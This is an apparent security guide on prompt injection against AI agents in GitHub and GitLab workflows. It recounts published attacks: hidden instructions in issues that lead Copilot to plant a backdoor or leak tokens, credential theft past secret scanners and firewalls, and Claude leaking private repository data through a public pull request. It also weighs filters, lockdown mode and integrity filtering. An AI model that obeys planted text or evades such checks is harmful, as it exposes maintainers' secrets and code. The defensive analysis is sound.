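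This is safe as long as the workflow doesn't fetch Oz's code and run it. Many workflows did, so GitHub has restricted the event twice. Since December 8, 2025, the workflow file has always come from the repository's default branch, according to GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025). Before that, an attacker could open a pull request against an old branch that still contained a vulnerable workflow. In June 2026, GitHub (2026) changed the standard checkout step to block unsafe checkouts under this event. Maintainers who need one must set allow-unsafe-pr-checkout, which GitHub named so that reviewers would notice it.

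The June change should also help against planted instruction files, since Oz's CLAUDE.md reaches the runner through the checkout. But GitHub designed these protections to keep strangers' code away from secrets, and ordinary text can also steer an agent. The change does nothing about the pull request's title and description, which a workflow can put into an agent's prompt without checking out any code.

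Projects normally store the key that an agent uses to call its model as a secret, so a review agent that starts on `pull_request` can't get the key when the pull request comes from a fork. This gives projects a reason to use `pull_request_target`, which provides access to secrets even for forks, although GitHub advises using `pull_request` when a workflow doesn't need the extra access. Triage agents don't have this problem because the workflow that responds to a new issue already has access to the secrets.

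### Approval before a workflow runs

GitHub can also hold a run until a maintainer approves it. GitHub (2021) introduced this for first-time contributors because people were submitting pull requests that mined cryptocurrency on GitHub's machines. Repositories, organizations and enterprises can each set their own approval requirements. As of May 2026, GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks* told maintainers to review the changed files, especially any changes to workflows, before approving a run. GitHub deletes runs that have waited more than 30 days for approval.

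Approval is a weaker check against malicious instructions to agents than against cryptominers, because the maintainer is looking for dangerous code and the instruction may be in the title, the description or a harmless-looking Markdown file. If a project requires approval only for first-time contributors, Oz can avoid the check by first getting a small fix merged. Workflows that use pull_request_target run without approval regardless of the setting, as do runs that start from issues.

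### Agents that ignore outsiders, and agents that don't

Copilot cloud agent has a stricter rule. As of June 2026, GitHub said only people with write access could start it. If Oz mentions Copilot in a comment, no run starts, and GitHub withholds the comment from the agent even if Dana starts it later.

GitHub adds a second check after the agent has finished. Unless the project has turned this check off, workflows don't run on Copilot's pull request until someone with write access has reviewed the code and approved the workflows. Copilot normally pushes to a branch in the repository itself, so without the check, a workflow could run Copilot's code with the same secrets that Dana's code would get, even if the code came from a suggestion in Oz's issue.

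Copilot automations run the same agent on a schedule or in response to events. By default, GitHub ignores events from users without write access, but a project can opt in to them. A public project has reason to opt in if it wants an automation to sort bug reports from these users. GitHub's main protection is then the list of tools the project chooses for each automation. An automation that can only apply labels can do little harm if it follows a bad instruction.

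One automation can also start another by opening an issue or a pull request. Suppose acme has a triage automation that accepts outsiders' issues and posts a summary of each as a new issue. If a second automation trusts the account that posted the summary, Oz's request passes the trigger rule even though Oz's own account might not. GitHub acknowledges that such chains are possible and says that workflows on the resulting pull request still wait for approval. This keeps the proposed code from running without approval, but the second agent may already have read the summary and acted on it.

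GitHub Agentic Workflows can instead let outsiders start runs on public projects. GitHub's *Example*, a July 2026 guide to automated maintenance, recommends a workflow, Repo Assist, that runs on every new issue and pull request, including those from strangers. It adds labels and comments, and agents that change code wait for its result. The guide relies more on filtering by author and limiting what the agent can do than on restricting who can start it.

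Maintainers can still prevent some runs. They can cap the number of runs in a given period so that a flood of issues doesn't use up their budget. They can also skip a run before the agent starts, based on the event and the author's association with the repository. In GitHub's example, a moderation workflow skips comments from owners, members and collaborators because it doesn't need to moderate them, so it runs only for outsiders, which is the reverse of Copilot's rule.

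### A maintainer assigns an outsider's issue

Checking that the person who starts an agent has write access doesn't protect against text written by someone else. The security company Trail of Bits demonstrated this in August 2025 in *Prompt injection engineering for attackers*, using a small web application it had built for the purpose. In the demonstration, an outsider files an issue asking for Spanish and French support and includes instructions in markup that GitHub doesn't display. A maintainer assigns the issue to Copilot, which adds the languages and a backdoor, and the maintainer merges the result. Once the new version is running, the outsider can send commands to the server.

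Several safeguards were in place, and the attack got past each of them:

- The trigger rule checked the maintainer, who had every right to start the agent.
- GitHub removed HTML comments from the issue before Copilot received it, but the instructions were in a different kind of markup.
- A firewall limited the agent to approved addresses. These included GitHub's own file hosting, where the attacker had put a script.
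- The maintainer could review the pull request, but the backdoor was in a lock file, a long generated list of dependencies that programmers rarely read closely.

Trail of Bits played both the attacker and the maintainer, and didn't report how often the attack works. The attack also needed a careless merge. But GitHub intends people to assign reasonable feature requests to Copilot, as the maintainer did here.

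By June 2026, GitHub said it filtered hidden characters from the text it passed to Copilot. Its only example was HTML comments, so it is unclear whether the markup from the demonstration would still get through. GitHub also said that it scanned Copilot's code for security problems, ran Copilot code review on it, and compared new dependencies with a database of known malware. The database check might not catch this backdoor, because the attacker kept the name of a legitimate package and changed only the address it came from.

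A person can start an agent without knowing it. Researchers at Orca Security studied GitHub Codespaces, which gives a developer a ready-made workspace in the cloud. When someone opened a workspace from an issue, GitHub immediately gave the issue's description to the workspace's Copilot assistant as a prompt. An outsider could hide instructions in that description, and a developer who only wanted to look at the code would trigger them by opening the workspace. In the researchers' attack, Copilot read a file outside the folder it was supposed to stay in and leaked a token that gave write access to the repository.

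Orca called the flaw RoguePilot. The Hacker News (2026) reported in February that Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had patched it. Orca advised vendors to stop prompting agents automatically with text from issues and pull requests. This would give the developer a chance to read an issue before the agent does, though the developer still wouldn't see any hidden text.

### Comment and Control

Guan and his colleagues demonstrated three credential thefts in April 2026. According to Guan (2026), *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*, only the attack on Copilot needed someone other than the attacker to start the agent. The title is a pun on "command and control", the channel an attacker uses to direct a hijacked machine. In these attacks the channel was GitHub, which carried both the instructions and the stolen credentials.

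| Agent | What starts it | What failed | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | An outsider's pull request | The title went straight into the prompt of an agent with a shell and the workflow's credentials | Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10, blocked one command, updated its documentation and paid $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action | An outsider's issue | The issue and its comments went into the prompt of an agent that could post publicly | Google accepted the report and paid $1,337 |
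| Copilot agent | A person who assigns the issue | Hidden text reached an agent that could read other processes' credentials | GitHub closed the report, reopened it and paid $500 |

The attack on Claude works only if the project gives secrets to outsiders' pull requests, for instance through pull_request_target. The plain pull_request event withholds secrets from forks' pull requests, so there would have been no key to steal. The Gemini attack came through an issue, where this protection doesn't apply.

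GitHub had done the most to prevent such a theft from its agent, Copilot. It removed sensitive variables from the agent's shell, scanned the agent's commits for secrets, and put a firewall around it. Guan got past all three. The variables were still present in neighbouring processes that the shell could inspect. The scanner looked for tokens in their usual format and missed the encoded version. The firewall had to allow traffic to GitHub, so an ordinary commit carried the credentials out. GitHub at first said it couldn't reproduce the attack and called it a known issue. After Guan showed from the program's code that GitHub had meant to prevent the attack, GitHub reopened the report and described the cause as an "architectural limitation".

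Guan hid the instructions for Copilot in an HTML comment. Trail of Bits had found that GitHub was stripping such comments in August 2025, and GitHub's June 2026 documentation describes the same filtering. Copilot may have received a filtered copy of the issue and then fetched the raw version with one of its tools, but neither account establishes whether it did. Until that is known, a maintainer shouldn't rely on the filter.

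Anthropic told Guan that its security review action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". That position is defensible for a tool meant for trusted pull requests, but only if users know about it. Lyons (2026) reported in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that none of the three companies had published an advisory or assigned a CVE, the public identifier that security tools use to warn about a flaw. Guan said some users had pinned a vulnerable version. Those users would have had no automatic warning to update.

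Guan also considers Anthropic's fix weak, because another command can retrieve the same credentials that the blocked command could. He recommends listing the few tools an agent needs and blocking everything else. An agent that only summarizes issues, for example, doesn't need a token that can write to the repository.

### Two routes from an issue into a workflow

Guan's examples were popular products, but projects write most of their workflows themselves. In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (May 2026), Wang, Hou and colleagues studied how often these workflows let an outsider's text reach an agent. They began with 1,033 actions that GitHub's marketplace lists as AI-assisted or that they found by searching. A language model classified the actions from their documentation, and its answers matched the researchers' own in 95.9% of the fields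 they checked.

Of the 1,033 actions, 453 accept a prompt from the workflow, and 371 pass the model's output to later steps. Only 21 can check who triggered the run. Among the ten most widely used, only Anthropic's main action and OpenAI's have such a check, and a project can switch it off. OpenAI had switched the check off in its Codex repository, where any user could start an agent that labelled new issues.

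That workflow illustrates both patterns in the study. It put the issue's title and text into the agent's prompt, so the person who wrote the issue could try to steer the agent directly, which Wang and colleagues call prompt-to-agent injection. A separate script then applied the labels in the agent's answer. In this second pattern, prompt-to-script injection, the attacker influences the model's answer and an ordinary script acts on it.

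The second pattern can do damage even if the model has no tools. GitHub's official template for summarizing new issues had a model write a one-paragraph summary, then pasted it into a shell command. If an attacker got the model to include the right punctuation, the shell would run the rest of the summary as a command. GitHub corrected the template in late February 2026, but the researchers found 93 workflows that still used the old version.

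The script in Google's example for Gemini CLI checked that the model had chosen valid labels, but not that it had returned the number of an issue it was supposed to be sorting. A malicious issue could therefore change the labels on a different issue. More than 100 workflows had copied this example or a close variant. Google fixed the example after the researchers reported the problem.

### How the detection tool works

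Wang and colleagues built a program called TaintAWI that reads workflow files and looks for both patterns without running anything. It uses taint analysis, a standard method for following untrusted data through a program. For each workflow, it does the following:

1. It marks every value an outsider can write as tainted, such as an issue's title or a commit message.
2. It draws a graph of how data moves between the steps and jobs of the workflow, and spreads the taint along the graph.
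3. If taint reaches the prompt of an agent with tools, it records a possible prompt-to-agent injection.
4. If taint reaches any model's prompt, it marks the model's output as tainted too.
5. If tainted output reaches a step that changes something, such as a shell command or a call to GitHub, it records a possible prompt-to-script injection.
6. It discards any path that an outsider can't trigger, because the workflow or the action checks who caused the run.

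Step 4 distinguishes TaintAWI from earlier tools. An ordinary analysis loses track of an issue's text when it reaches the model, because no code copies that text into the answer. TaintAWI assumes that anyone who can influence the model's prompt may also influence its answer. Without this rule, TaintAWI detected only 103 of the 496 cases it found with it in place.

In step 6, the program gives no credit for telling the model to ignore malicious instructions, since the model may not obey.

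### What the study found

TaintAWI examined 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories and reported 519 of them. The researchers reviewed every report by hand and judged 496 exploitable, a precision of 95.6%. Issues were the source in 86.5% of these cases and pull requests in 10.1%, which fits the table of events above. Of the exploitable workflows, 84.5% were open to prompt-to-script injection and 20.8% to prompt-to-agent injection, including some open to both.

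"Exploitable" here means that the path was open to an outsider, which left the project depending on its model to refuse an attacker's instructions. The researchers didn't attack the 496 workflows, so the figure doesn't show how many of the models would have obeyed. In Nakibly and Babo's replay of real attacks, four of the five models obeyed none of them.

The study is less informative about what TaintAWI misses. The researchers compared it with four other tools on 496 cases, all taken from TaintAWI's own reports, so it could hardly have missed any. It missed none, and the other tools missed at least 418 each. The researchers also sampled 400 alerts that only the other tools had raised and found 13 real vulnerabilities among them. Since those tools raised thousands of alerts, the total number TaintAWI missed could be much higher than 13.

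Of the 496 cases, 343 were previously unknown. Wang and colleagues prioritized 187 in repositories that seemed to be in use. For 102 of these, they found no private way to report the problem and had to ask the maintainers for one first. They reported the other 85, and by the time they published, maintainers had accepted or fixed 24.

The results also show how much a built-in check on the caller helps. Each share in this table is the number of cases the study confirmed for an action, divided by the number of workflows it found for that action.

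| Action | Checks who caused the run | Workflows | Confirmed cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's claude-code-action | Yes | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |
| OpenAI's codex-action | Yes | 492 | 14 | 2.8% |
| Anthropic's base action | No | 227 | 20 | 8.8% |
| Google's run-gemini-cli | No | 244 | 31 | 12.7% |
| GitHub's ai-inference | No | 795 | 393 | 49.4% |

Some of this difference comes from how people use the actions. They use ai-inference largely to process new issues, often with GitHub's flawed template, while many start Claude by mentioning it in a comment. But different models are unlikely to explain the gap between Anthropic's two actions, since both run Claude. Maintainers rarely add a check when the action lacks one. Among the 881 workflows where outsiders' text could reach a prompt or script, 335 had an effective check in the action and only 56 had one in the workflow itself.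 An action that refuses outsiders by default therefore protects the many projects whose maintainers wouldn't have written a check.

For workflows that have to accept outsiders, Wang and colleagues recommend checking the model's output against a fixed list before a script uses it. This works well for labels, provided the script also checks which issue it is changing. They also suggest giving the agent only the issue's number and letting it fetch the text with a restricted command. That keeps Oz's words out of the developer's instructions, and Isbarov and colleagues found that models are less likely to follow text that doesn't arrive as instructions. But the agent still reads what Oz wrote, and because TaintAWI follows only text that the workflow itself passes along, it could report the workflow as clean even if the issue is malicious.

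## Filtering content before the agent sees it

Even if only Dana can start an agent, the agent may still read text that Oz wrote. A filter can remove some of that text before the model receives it. GitHub and GitLab have built filters based on three criteria: whether a person could see the text on the page, whether its wording resembles an attack, and who wrote it.

The table shows how each would treat four things an agent might find on acme/sdk.

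| Text on acme/sdk | Visibility filter | Wording filter | Author filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oz's bug report, with an instruction in an HTML comment | Removes the comment and keeps the report | Blocks it if it recognizes the instruction | Removes the whole report |
| Oz's bug report, with an instruction in plain sight | Keeps everything | Blocks it if it recognizes the instruction | Removes the whole report |
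| An honest bug report from Oz | Keeps it | Keeps it, barring a false alarm | Removes it |
| A visible instruction posted from Dana's stolen account | Keeps it | Blocks it if it recognizes the instruction | Keeps it |

The author filter stops both of Oz's attacks without having to recognize either, but the agent never sees Oz's honest report.

### Text that people can't see

In December 2025, GitHub announced that its MCP server now cleans the text of issues and pull requests before passing it to a model. The server removes invisible Unicode characters, strips unsafe HTML tags and attributes, and deletes the parts of code blocks that GitHub doesn't display. In GitHub's example of such a code block, a reader sees one line of Python, but the raw text also contains a request for a list of the user's private repositories. The cleaning is on by default. Copilot has a similar filter, which drops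 hidden characters and HTML comments.

Maintainers can judge only what they can see, so it makes sense for the agent to read the same text. Removing comments also works against attacks that people have hidden in them. No model carried out any of Nakibly and Babo's 43 attacks once the comments were gone.

But the filter doesn't remove visible instructions, such as the one Guan put in a pull request's title, even if nobody reads them before the agent does. People hardly read some visible text, such as the lock file where Trail of Bits had Copilot place a backdoor.

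GitHub says it cleans issues and pull requests but doesn't mention files, so the cleaning as described offers no protection against malicious text in a README or a program's output. An agent with several tools may also get the raw text of an issue from a tool that doesn't clean it, as may have happened in Guan's attack on Copilot.

### Text that looks like an attack

GitLab scans the text that its agents send to a model for signs of prompt injection, using a service from the security company HiddenLayer. The scan runs on the server, so it covers flows, chat and agents in an editor. The owner of a group can choose one of three modes:

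- No checks: GitLab doesn't scan, and sends no prompt data to outside services.
- Log only: GitLab scans and records what it finds, but lets the request continue.
- Interrupt: GitLab scans and blocks any request that it identifies as an attempted injection.

As of June 2026, GitLab.com only logged attempts by default. In August, GitLab said that it "logs or blocks" attempts, without naming a default, so an owner who wants blocking should check the setting. GitLab proposed the setting in December 2025, in *Add a top-level group setting to control prompt scanning*, and put it behind a feature flag, a switch that controls who sees a new feature, so some owners may not have had the choice.

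In the default mode, an agent that reads Oz's planted instruction may still follow it. The log may help acme work out what happened, but it prevents harm only if someone reads it in time.

*Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, calls content filtering "a cat-and-mouse game". Attackers learn to rephrase an instruction, split it between several fields or surround it with harmless text. Zenity Labs got past Cursor's refusal just by rewording. Maintainers can make the filter stricter, but then it rejects more legitimate text, until the false alarms make it unusable.

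False alarms are a serious problem because attacks are so rare. Nakibly and Babo found about one hidden attack per 3.3 million items. A scanner that caught every attack but wrongly flagged one harmless item in 1,000 would raise about 3,300 false alarms for each real attack. A well-known project attracts more attacks than average, which means fewer false alarms per attack, but a security project whose users discuss prompt injection in its issues would also get more false alarms.

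Blocking may also allow anyone who can trigger the scanner to stop the agent from working. For example, Oz could put an obvious injection in an issue to keep acme's agent from finishing its work on that issue.

GitLab also wraps some content in tags, such as `<git_diff>` around code changes and `<log>` around job logs, to get the model to treat it as material to analyze. David C considers marking outside text helpful but incomplete, and GitLab says its guardrails "do not eliminate all vulnerabilities".

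### Lockdown mode

Unlike read permissions, which apply regardless of who can write to an item, W(r), an author filter restricts what the agent sees based on who wrote it.

The simpler of GitHub's two author filters is lockdown mode, which GitHub added to its MCP server in December 2025. When a user turns it on, the server returns content from public repositories only if the author has push access, meaning write access to the repository. Private repositories are unaffected. What happens to other people's content depends on what the agent requests:

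| What the agent requests | Tool | If the author lacks push access |
|---|---|---|
| An issue | `issue_read` | The server returns an error |
| A pull request | `pull_request_read` | The server returns an error |
| An issue's comments or sub-issues | `issue_read` | The server drops those items and returns the rest |
| A pull request's comments, review comments or reviews | `pull_request_read` | The server drops those items and returns the rest |

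If Dana's assistant asks for Oz's issue, it gets an error. If it asks for the comments on Dana's own issue, it gets Sam's replies without Oz's. That can make a thread hard to follow, because Sam may be answering a question that the assistant can't see.

The December list doesn't include `get_file_contents`, which reads files, or `list_issues`, which returns several issues at once. By March 2026, GitHub was describing lockdown mode more broadly, as covering "issues, pull requests, comments, discussions, etc." A team that relies on lockdown mode should check whether it covers the tools its agent uses.

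### Faults in the permission check

To apply the rule, the server must check whether an author has push access, and in 2026 that check failed in several ways. By March, dsyme had reported in *Lockdown mode doesn't work from GitHub Actions GITHUB_TOKEN or other S2S tokens* that lockdown mode blocked everything in public repositories for agents using a workflow's token or, in many cases, a GitHub App token. The server looked up each author in the repository's list of collaborators, but GitHub returned an empty list because these tokens weren't allowed to read it. The server therefore treated every author, including the maintainers, as an outsider.

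The server also blocked most bots, which never appear among a repository's collaborators. Copilot was the only bot on the server's built-in list of trusted accounts.

In April, GitHub replaced the lookup with a direct request for each author's permission level and added its Actions bot to the trusted list. Aikido Intel's *AIKIDO-2026-10715* rates the old check as a high risk and warns that outsiders could have used it to get past the filter. It lists the problem as fixed in version 1.0.3. dsyme instead reported that the old check blocked too much, and gave steps to reproduce the problem. That account is better supported, because Aikido Intel doesn't demonstrate a bypass.

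The new check has a similar problem. Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) describes a developer's August 2026 test of lockdown mode on a public repository where he wasn't a collaborator. The server correctly withheld an outsider's issue, but it also withheld one from somebody who presumably had push access, because GitHub didn't allow the developer's token to look up that person's permission. If Dana's token has the same limitation, an assistant in lockdown mode couldn't read any issues on other/lib, including those written by the repository's maintainers. This is safe, but it may lead Dana to turn the mode off.

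A different fault affected servers that several people share. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026), versions from 0.22.0 until the fix in 1.1.2 kept one copy of the permission checker for the whole server and tied it to the first user who signed in. When anyone else made a request, the server ran the lockdown checks with the first user's credentials. The advisory reproduced in Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-48529* gives three consequences:

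- Lockdown mode makes an exception for a user's own posts, but the server compared names with the first user instead of the current one.
- The server judged whether a repository was private, and who had push access, from what the first user could see. It could therefore pass an outsider's text to the model.
- If the first user's token expired, the checks failed for everybody until someone restarted the server.

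On a public server, Oz might have been the first user. The server could then have wrongly treated Oz's issue as the current user's own post and shown it to Dana's assistant.

The advisory rates the flaw's severity as medium (6.0 out of 10). kerobbi (2026) wrote in *Lockdown mode*, the description of GitHub's May fix, that there was no authorization bypass and that each request's calls to GitHub ran under the user's own token. This seems to conflict with the advisory, but both can be true if kerobbi meant only the calls that fetch content, not the lockdown checks. In that case, nobody could fetch a repository they had no right to read, but the filter could still let through text it should have removed. GitHub now creates a separate checker for each request.

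### Integrity levels

Lockdown mode divides authors into two groups and gives maintainers no way to approve a single good issue from an outsider. GitHub Agentic Workflows have a more flexible filter, integrity filtering, which ranks each item by its author and by whether a maintainer has endorsed it. GitHub listed these levels in May 2026, from highest to lowest:

| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
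| merged | Merged pull requests and commits on the default branch, whoever wrote them |
| approved | Content from owners, members and collaborators; pull requests in public repositories that don't come from forks; everything in private repositories; content from trusted bots and users |
| unapproved | Content from contributors and first-time contributors |
| none | Everything else, including content from people with no association |
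| blocked | Content from users on the project's blocked list |

Pull requests that don't come from forks rank higher because only someone with write access can push a branch to the repository itself.

Maintainers set a minimum level for each workflow. When the agent uses a tool to read from GitHub, a gateway between the two checks every item, removes those below the minimum and passes the rest to the agent. The gateway logs each removed item, its author and the reason for removing it. Maintainers can start with a strict minimum and use the log to see whether the workflow is missing anything it needs.

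If nobody sets a minimum, GitHub sets it to "approved" for public repositories. It applies no filter by default to private and internal repositories, so agents there can read content from every user.

Maintainers can also change the level of a particular item. The gateway starts with the level in the table and then applies the first of these rules that fits:

1. If the author is on the blocked list, the item is blocked, whatever else applies to it.
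2. If the item has a refusal label, its level drops to "none".
3. If the author is on the trusted list, the level rises to "approved" unless it is already higher.
4. If the item has an approval label, the level rises in the same way.
5. Otherwise, the level doesn't change.

Projects choose the names of these labels. An organization can also keep shared lists of blocked users, trusted users and labels, which GitHub adds to each workflow's own lists.

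Maintainers who turn on an optional feature can also change an item's level with emoji reactions. By default, a thumbs-up or a heart from someone at the "approved" level raises an item to "approved", and a thumbs-down or a confused face lowers it to "none". According to GitHub Next, disapproval overrides every form of endorsement, though a blocked user stays blocked. GitHub Next's order of precedence doesn't include refusal labels, and GitHub's list of rules doesn't include reactions, so it is unclear which prevails when an issue has both a refusal label and a maintainer's thumbs-up.

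### Six items from acme

Suppose acme is on GitHub and runs a workflow with a minimum of "approved". The workflow's token can read acme/sdk and acme/billing. Acme uses the approval label "agent-approved". Dana has already merged one fix from Oz, who is now a CONTRIBUTOR.

| Item | Starting level | Change | Does the agent see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam's comment on acme/sdk | approved | No change | Yes |
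| A bug report on acme/sdk from someone new to the project | none | No change | No |
| Oz's latest pull request, from a fork | unapproved | No change | No |
| Oz's issue, which Dana has labelled "agent-approved" | unapproved | Rises to approved | Yes |
| Oz's earlier pull request, which Dana merged | merged | No change | Yes |
| A colleague's issue on acme/billing that quotes a customer's email | approved | No change | Yes |

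The agent sees four of the six items, and three of those contain text written by an outsider. Dana reviewed two of the three. The third is the customer's email, which passes the filter because acme/billing is private, although nobody at acme may have checked it for instructions.

Lockdown mode should hide all the items on acme/sdk except Sam's comment, because Oz doesn't have push access. It wouldn't matter that Dana had approved one of Oz's contributions and merged another.

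With a minimum of "merged", the agent would see only Oz's earlier pull request. GitHub Next recommends that level for agents that review or refactor code. It suits refactoring, since the agent can work from code that maintainers have already accepted. It seems too strict for a reviewer, because the gateway would remove the unmerged pull request waiting for review. The agent also couldn't read an issue describing its task, even one from Dana.

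If acme put Oz on the blocked list, the gateway would remove even the merged pull request. Oz's code would still be in acme/sdk, and an agent with a copy of the repository could read it there. The gateway filters only what comes through GitHub's MCP server and command-line program, so it wouldn't catch a planted CLAUDE.md that the checkout step had already copied to the runner, or an issue title that the workflow put straight into the prompt.

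### Decentralized information flow control

Integrity filtering is based on decentralized information flow control, an established method for tracking where data may go and how far to trust it. Every agent and every resource, such as an issue or a file, has two labels, and each label is a set of tags. The secrecy label S records where data came from, and the integrity label I records how trustworthy it is. For an agent a and a resource r, GitHub Next gives two rules:

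- The agent may read r only if S(r) ⊆ S(a) and I(r) ⊇ I(a).
- The agent may write to r only if S(r) ⊇ S(a) and I(r) ⊆ I(a).

The symbol ⊆ means "is a subset of, or equal to", and ⊇ means "is a superset of, or equal to". I(a) is the minimum integrity that agent a accepts.

The integrity levels fit these rules if each level includes the tags of the levels below it. A merged commit would then have the tags {unapproved, approved, merged}, and Oz's latest pull request would have only {unapproved}. An agent whose minimum level is "approved" requires {unapproved, approved}, so it may read the commit, but the gateway removes the pull request because it lacks the "approved" tag.

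The rule for writing prevents an agent that accepts untrusted text from changing something more trusted. A triage agent that reads everyone's issues has an empty integrity label, so it can write only to resources whose label is also empty. If the main branch requires the "merged" tag, the agent can't push to it, whatever the model attempts after reading Oz's issue. David C's rule, that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing, has much the same effect. Under the rule for writing, the agent's privileges are low from the start, so nothing has to detect when it reads Oz's text.

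Secrecy tags limit where an agent can write. An agent cleared to read acme/billing would have the tag repo:acme/billing. A public issue on acme/sdk has no secrecy tags, so S(r) is not a superset of S(a), and the agent couldn't comment there. This would stop the theft in which Dana's agent reads the billing code and posts it publicly. However, GitHub Next says that GitHub Agentic Workflows track secrecy but do not yet enforce it.

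The software that applies the rules, called the reference monitor, compares sets of tags and does not depend on what the tags mean. A separate component, the guard, contains the logic specific to GitHub and assigns the tags. To add a source such as Jira, GitHub would have to write a new guard but would not have to change the monitor. GitHub Next names FIDES as another project that takes a similar approach to securing agents.

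This design makes the monitor simple, but the result depends on the guard's labels, and GitHub has had to correct several. GitHub's March 2026 release notes for the gateway, *v0.2.7*, describe three cases. GitHub sometimes returned issues without their author association, so the guard had to fetch it separately to avoid removing legitimate content. The guard gave Copilot's coding agent the level "none" because it didn't recognize the account. It also left the results of repository searches unlabelled.

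In March, to fix false alarms, GitHub stopped labelling comments individually and gave each list of comments the label of the resource it belonged to. If the guard still works this way, Oz's comment in a thread that Dana started might pass as approved. However, GitHub Next says that the guard assigns a level to a review comment according to its author, which suggests that it checks comments individually. Teams can test this by having an outsider comment on a member's issue and checking whether the agent can read the comment.

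### Trusted authors and untrusted text

Integrity filtering treats whatever the maintainers endorse as trusted, so it fails if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account. GitHub Next acknowledges that the filter would still label the attacker's comments "approved", and relies on the firewall, the sandbox and restrictions on the agent's output to limit the damage.

Once acme discovers that someone has stolen Sam's account, it can put Sam on the blocked list. This protects the agent but not necessarily the steps that run before it. Some workflows use those steps to gather material for the agent with GitHub's command-line program. During those steps, as of May 2026, GitHub applied the minimum level but not the lists of users and labels. Sam's comments would still count as approved there, and a step could save them to a file that the agent later reads.

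Items in private repositories count as approved regardless of who wrote them. This includes customer tickets that a company copies into a private GitHub repository, which resemble the strangers' emails that support desks bring into private GitLab projects. Raising the minimum to "merged" would remove the tickets, but also every other issue. It is better to have the copying software add a refusal label to each ticket, which lowers it to "none". The company also has to set a minimum, since private repositories have no minimum by default.

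GitHub may label people CONTRIBUTOR when their organization membership is private, which can make colleagues look like outsiders. cbeaulieu-gt (2026), in *fix(pr-review): API-fallback collaborator check + authorized_users input*, found that an automated reviewer was rejecting maintainers' own pull requests for this reason. rwgk (2026), in *[no-ci] Use collaborator permission API for restricted-paths-guard trust check*, found a related problem in an NVIDIA project, where GitHub could label a pull request from a fork CONTRIBUTOR even if its author belonged to the organization and had permission to maintain the repository.

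GitHub seems to have addressed this. According to its later release notes, *v0.2.17*, integrity filtering has used people's actual permission levels since March 31, 2026. But GitHub's May description of the levels still referred only to author associations, so it is unclear how the two combine. A team can avoid the problem by adding affected colleagues to the trusted list. Otherwise, the usual result is that the agent misses a colleague's comment, which is inconvenient but not dangerous.

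The opposite mistake, approving comments that should be filtered out, is more serious. Under GitHub's levels, a MEMBER's comments count as approved even if that person has only Read access to the repository. Lockdown mode would remove those comments because it requires the commenter to have push access.

### What an approval covers

An approval label can also extend trust to people who aren't maintainers. GitHub describes these labels as a way for maintainers to endorse an item, but its rule depends only on whether the label is present, and anyone with at least the Triage role can add one. The rule for reactions is stricter because the gateway checks the level of the person who reacted.

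A triage agent may be able to add labels too. Suppose acme has one agent that sorts strangers' issues and another that writes code from approved ones. If Oz gets the first agent to add "agent-approved" to Oz's issue, the second agent will read it. Acme can prevent this by limiting the first agent to a fixed list of labels that excludes the approval label.

Oz can also edit an issue after Dana has labelled it as approved, and neither GitHub's rules nor GitHub Next's account covers edits. As described, the label applies to the issue rather than to a particular version of its text, so the edited issue would still count as approved. Unless GitHub handles this elsewhere, a team that uses approval labels needs its own automation to remove the label after each edit, before the agent next reads the issue. A merged commit doesn't have this problem, because changing its contents creates a new commit.

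Dana may also approve text without having seen all of it. If Oz's issue contains an HTML comment, which the rendered page doesn't show, Dana may see only a sensible request and add the label. The author filter then lets the whole issue through, including the comment. Projects that let maintainers approve outsiders' text therefore also need a visibility filter, so that the agent receives only what the maintainer could read.

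### Agents that have to read strangers' text

A triage agent needs to read what strangers write to do much of its job. In March 2026, GitHub listed several kinds of workflow that it considered safe to run with lockdown mode off, with suitable controls. These included workflows that sort and plan issues, detect spam, produce public statistics, or respond to commands in comments after checking the commenter's permissions.

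For triage with integrity filtering, both GitHub and GitHub Next suggest a minimum level of "unapproved", which excludes content from people with no history in the project. GitHub lowered the minimum for its own Repo Assist workflow to "unapproved" in March 2026 so that the workflow would work in more situations.

This setting would stop most of the outside attackers in Nakibly and Babo's census, who had no association with the projects they attacked. But it would also exclude many honest users. Someone who uses acme's SDK every day and reports a bug for the first time normally has the association NONE, so the gateway would remove the report. The setting works for a project that mainly wants help with issues from its regular contributors, but a project that wants an agent to sort every bug report has to set the minimum to "none".

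At the "none" level, the gateway removes only content from blocked users, so the project has to limit what the agent can do with the text. GitHub recommends this level for spam detection and similar work, provided a person reviews the agent's output before it is applied.

GitLab suggests dividing the work between two agents. A reader agent examines a merge request and writes an analysis, but has no tools for posting or changing anything. A writer agent turns the analysis into a comment and posts it, but can't read the merge request. If Oz hides an instruction in the code, only the reader agent sees it directly, and the writer agent gets the reader's paraphrase. GitLab accepts that an attack may spoil the analysis but considers the injection blocked.

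That claim is too strong. The reader's analysis is the output of a model that has read Oz's text, and Wang and colleagues rightly treat such output as untrusted. Oz could try to get the reader to include a new instruction in the analysis, or a password from a file it can open, and the writer might post either one. GitLab's sample prompt for the writer also has a space for the merge request's details, which could include Oz's title and description. The division is still useful because the writer's only tool posts comments, so Oz can't use it to run a command or change code. But a public comment could still leak anything the reader can read.

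## Limiting an agent to chosen projects and stopping leaks between them

No filter catches every planted instruction, and a triage agent has to read text from strangers. A company can still prevent a leak by denying the agent access to private projects, or by limiting where the agent can send what it has read. In May 2025, researchers reported two leaks, one on each platform, that happened with neither limit in place.

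### Two leaks from May 2025

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a leak between repositories on GitHub. The researchers set up an account with a public repository and several private ones. They connected Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat program, to the account through GitHub's MCP server and planted instructions in an issue on the public repository. When the user asked Claude to look at the open issues, it read the planted instructions, fetched material from the private repositories and published it in a pull request on the public one. Anyone could then read the user's salary, a plan to move to South America and details of a private project.

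GitHub's rules allowed every step. Outsiders may open issues on a public repository, the user's token could read the private ones, and the user was allowed to publish in the public one. Invariant Labs therefore called the problem architectural, "not a flaw in the GitHub MCP server code itself", and said GitHub couldn't fix it by patching the server. The model was Claude 4 Opus, then a new model.

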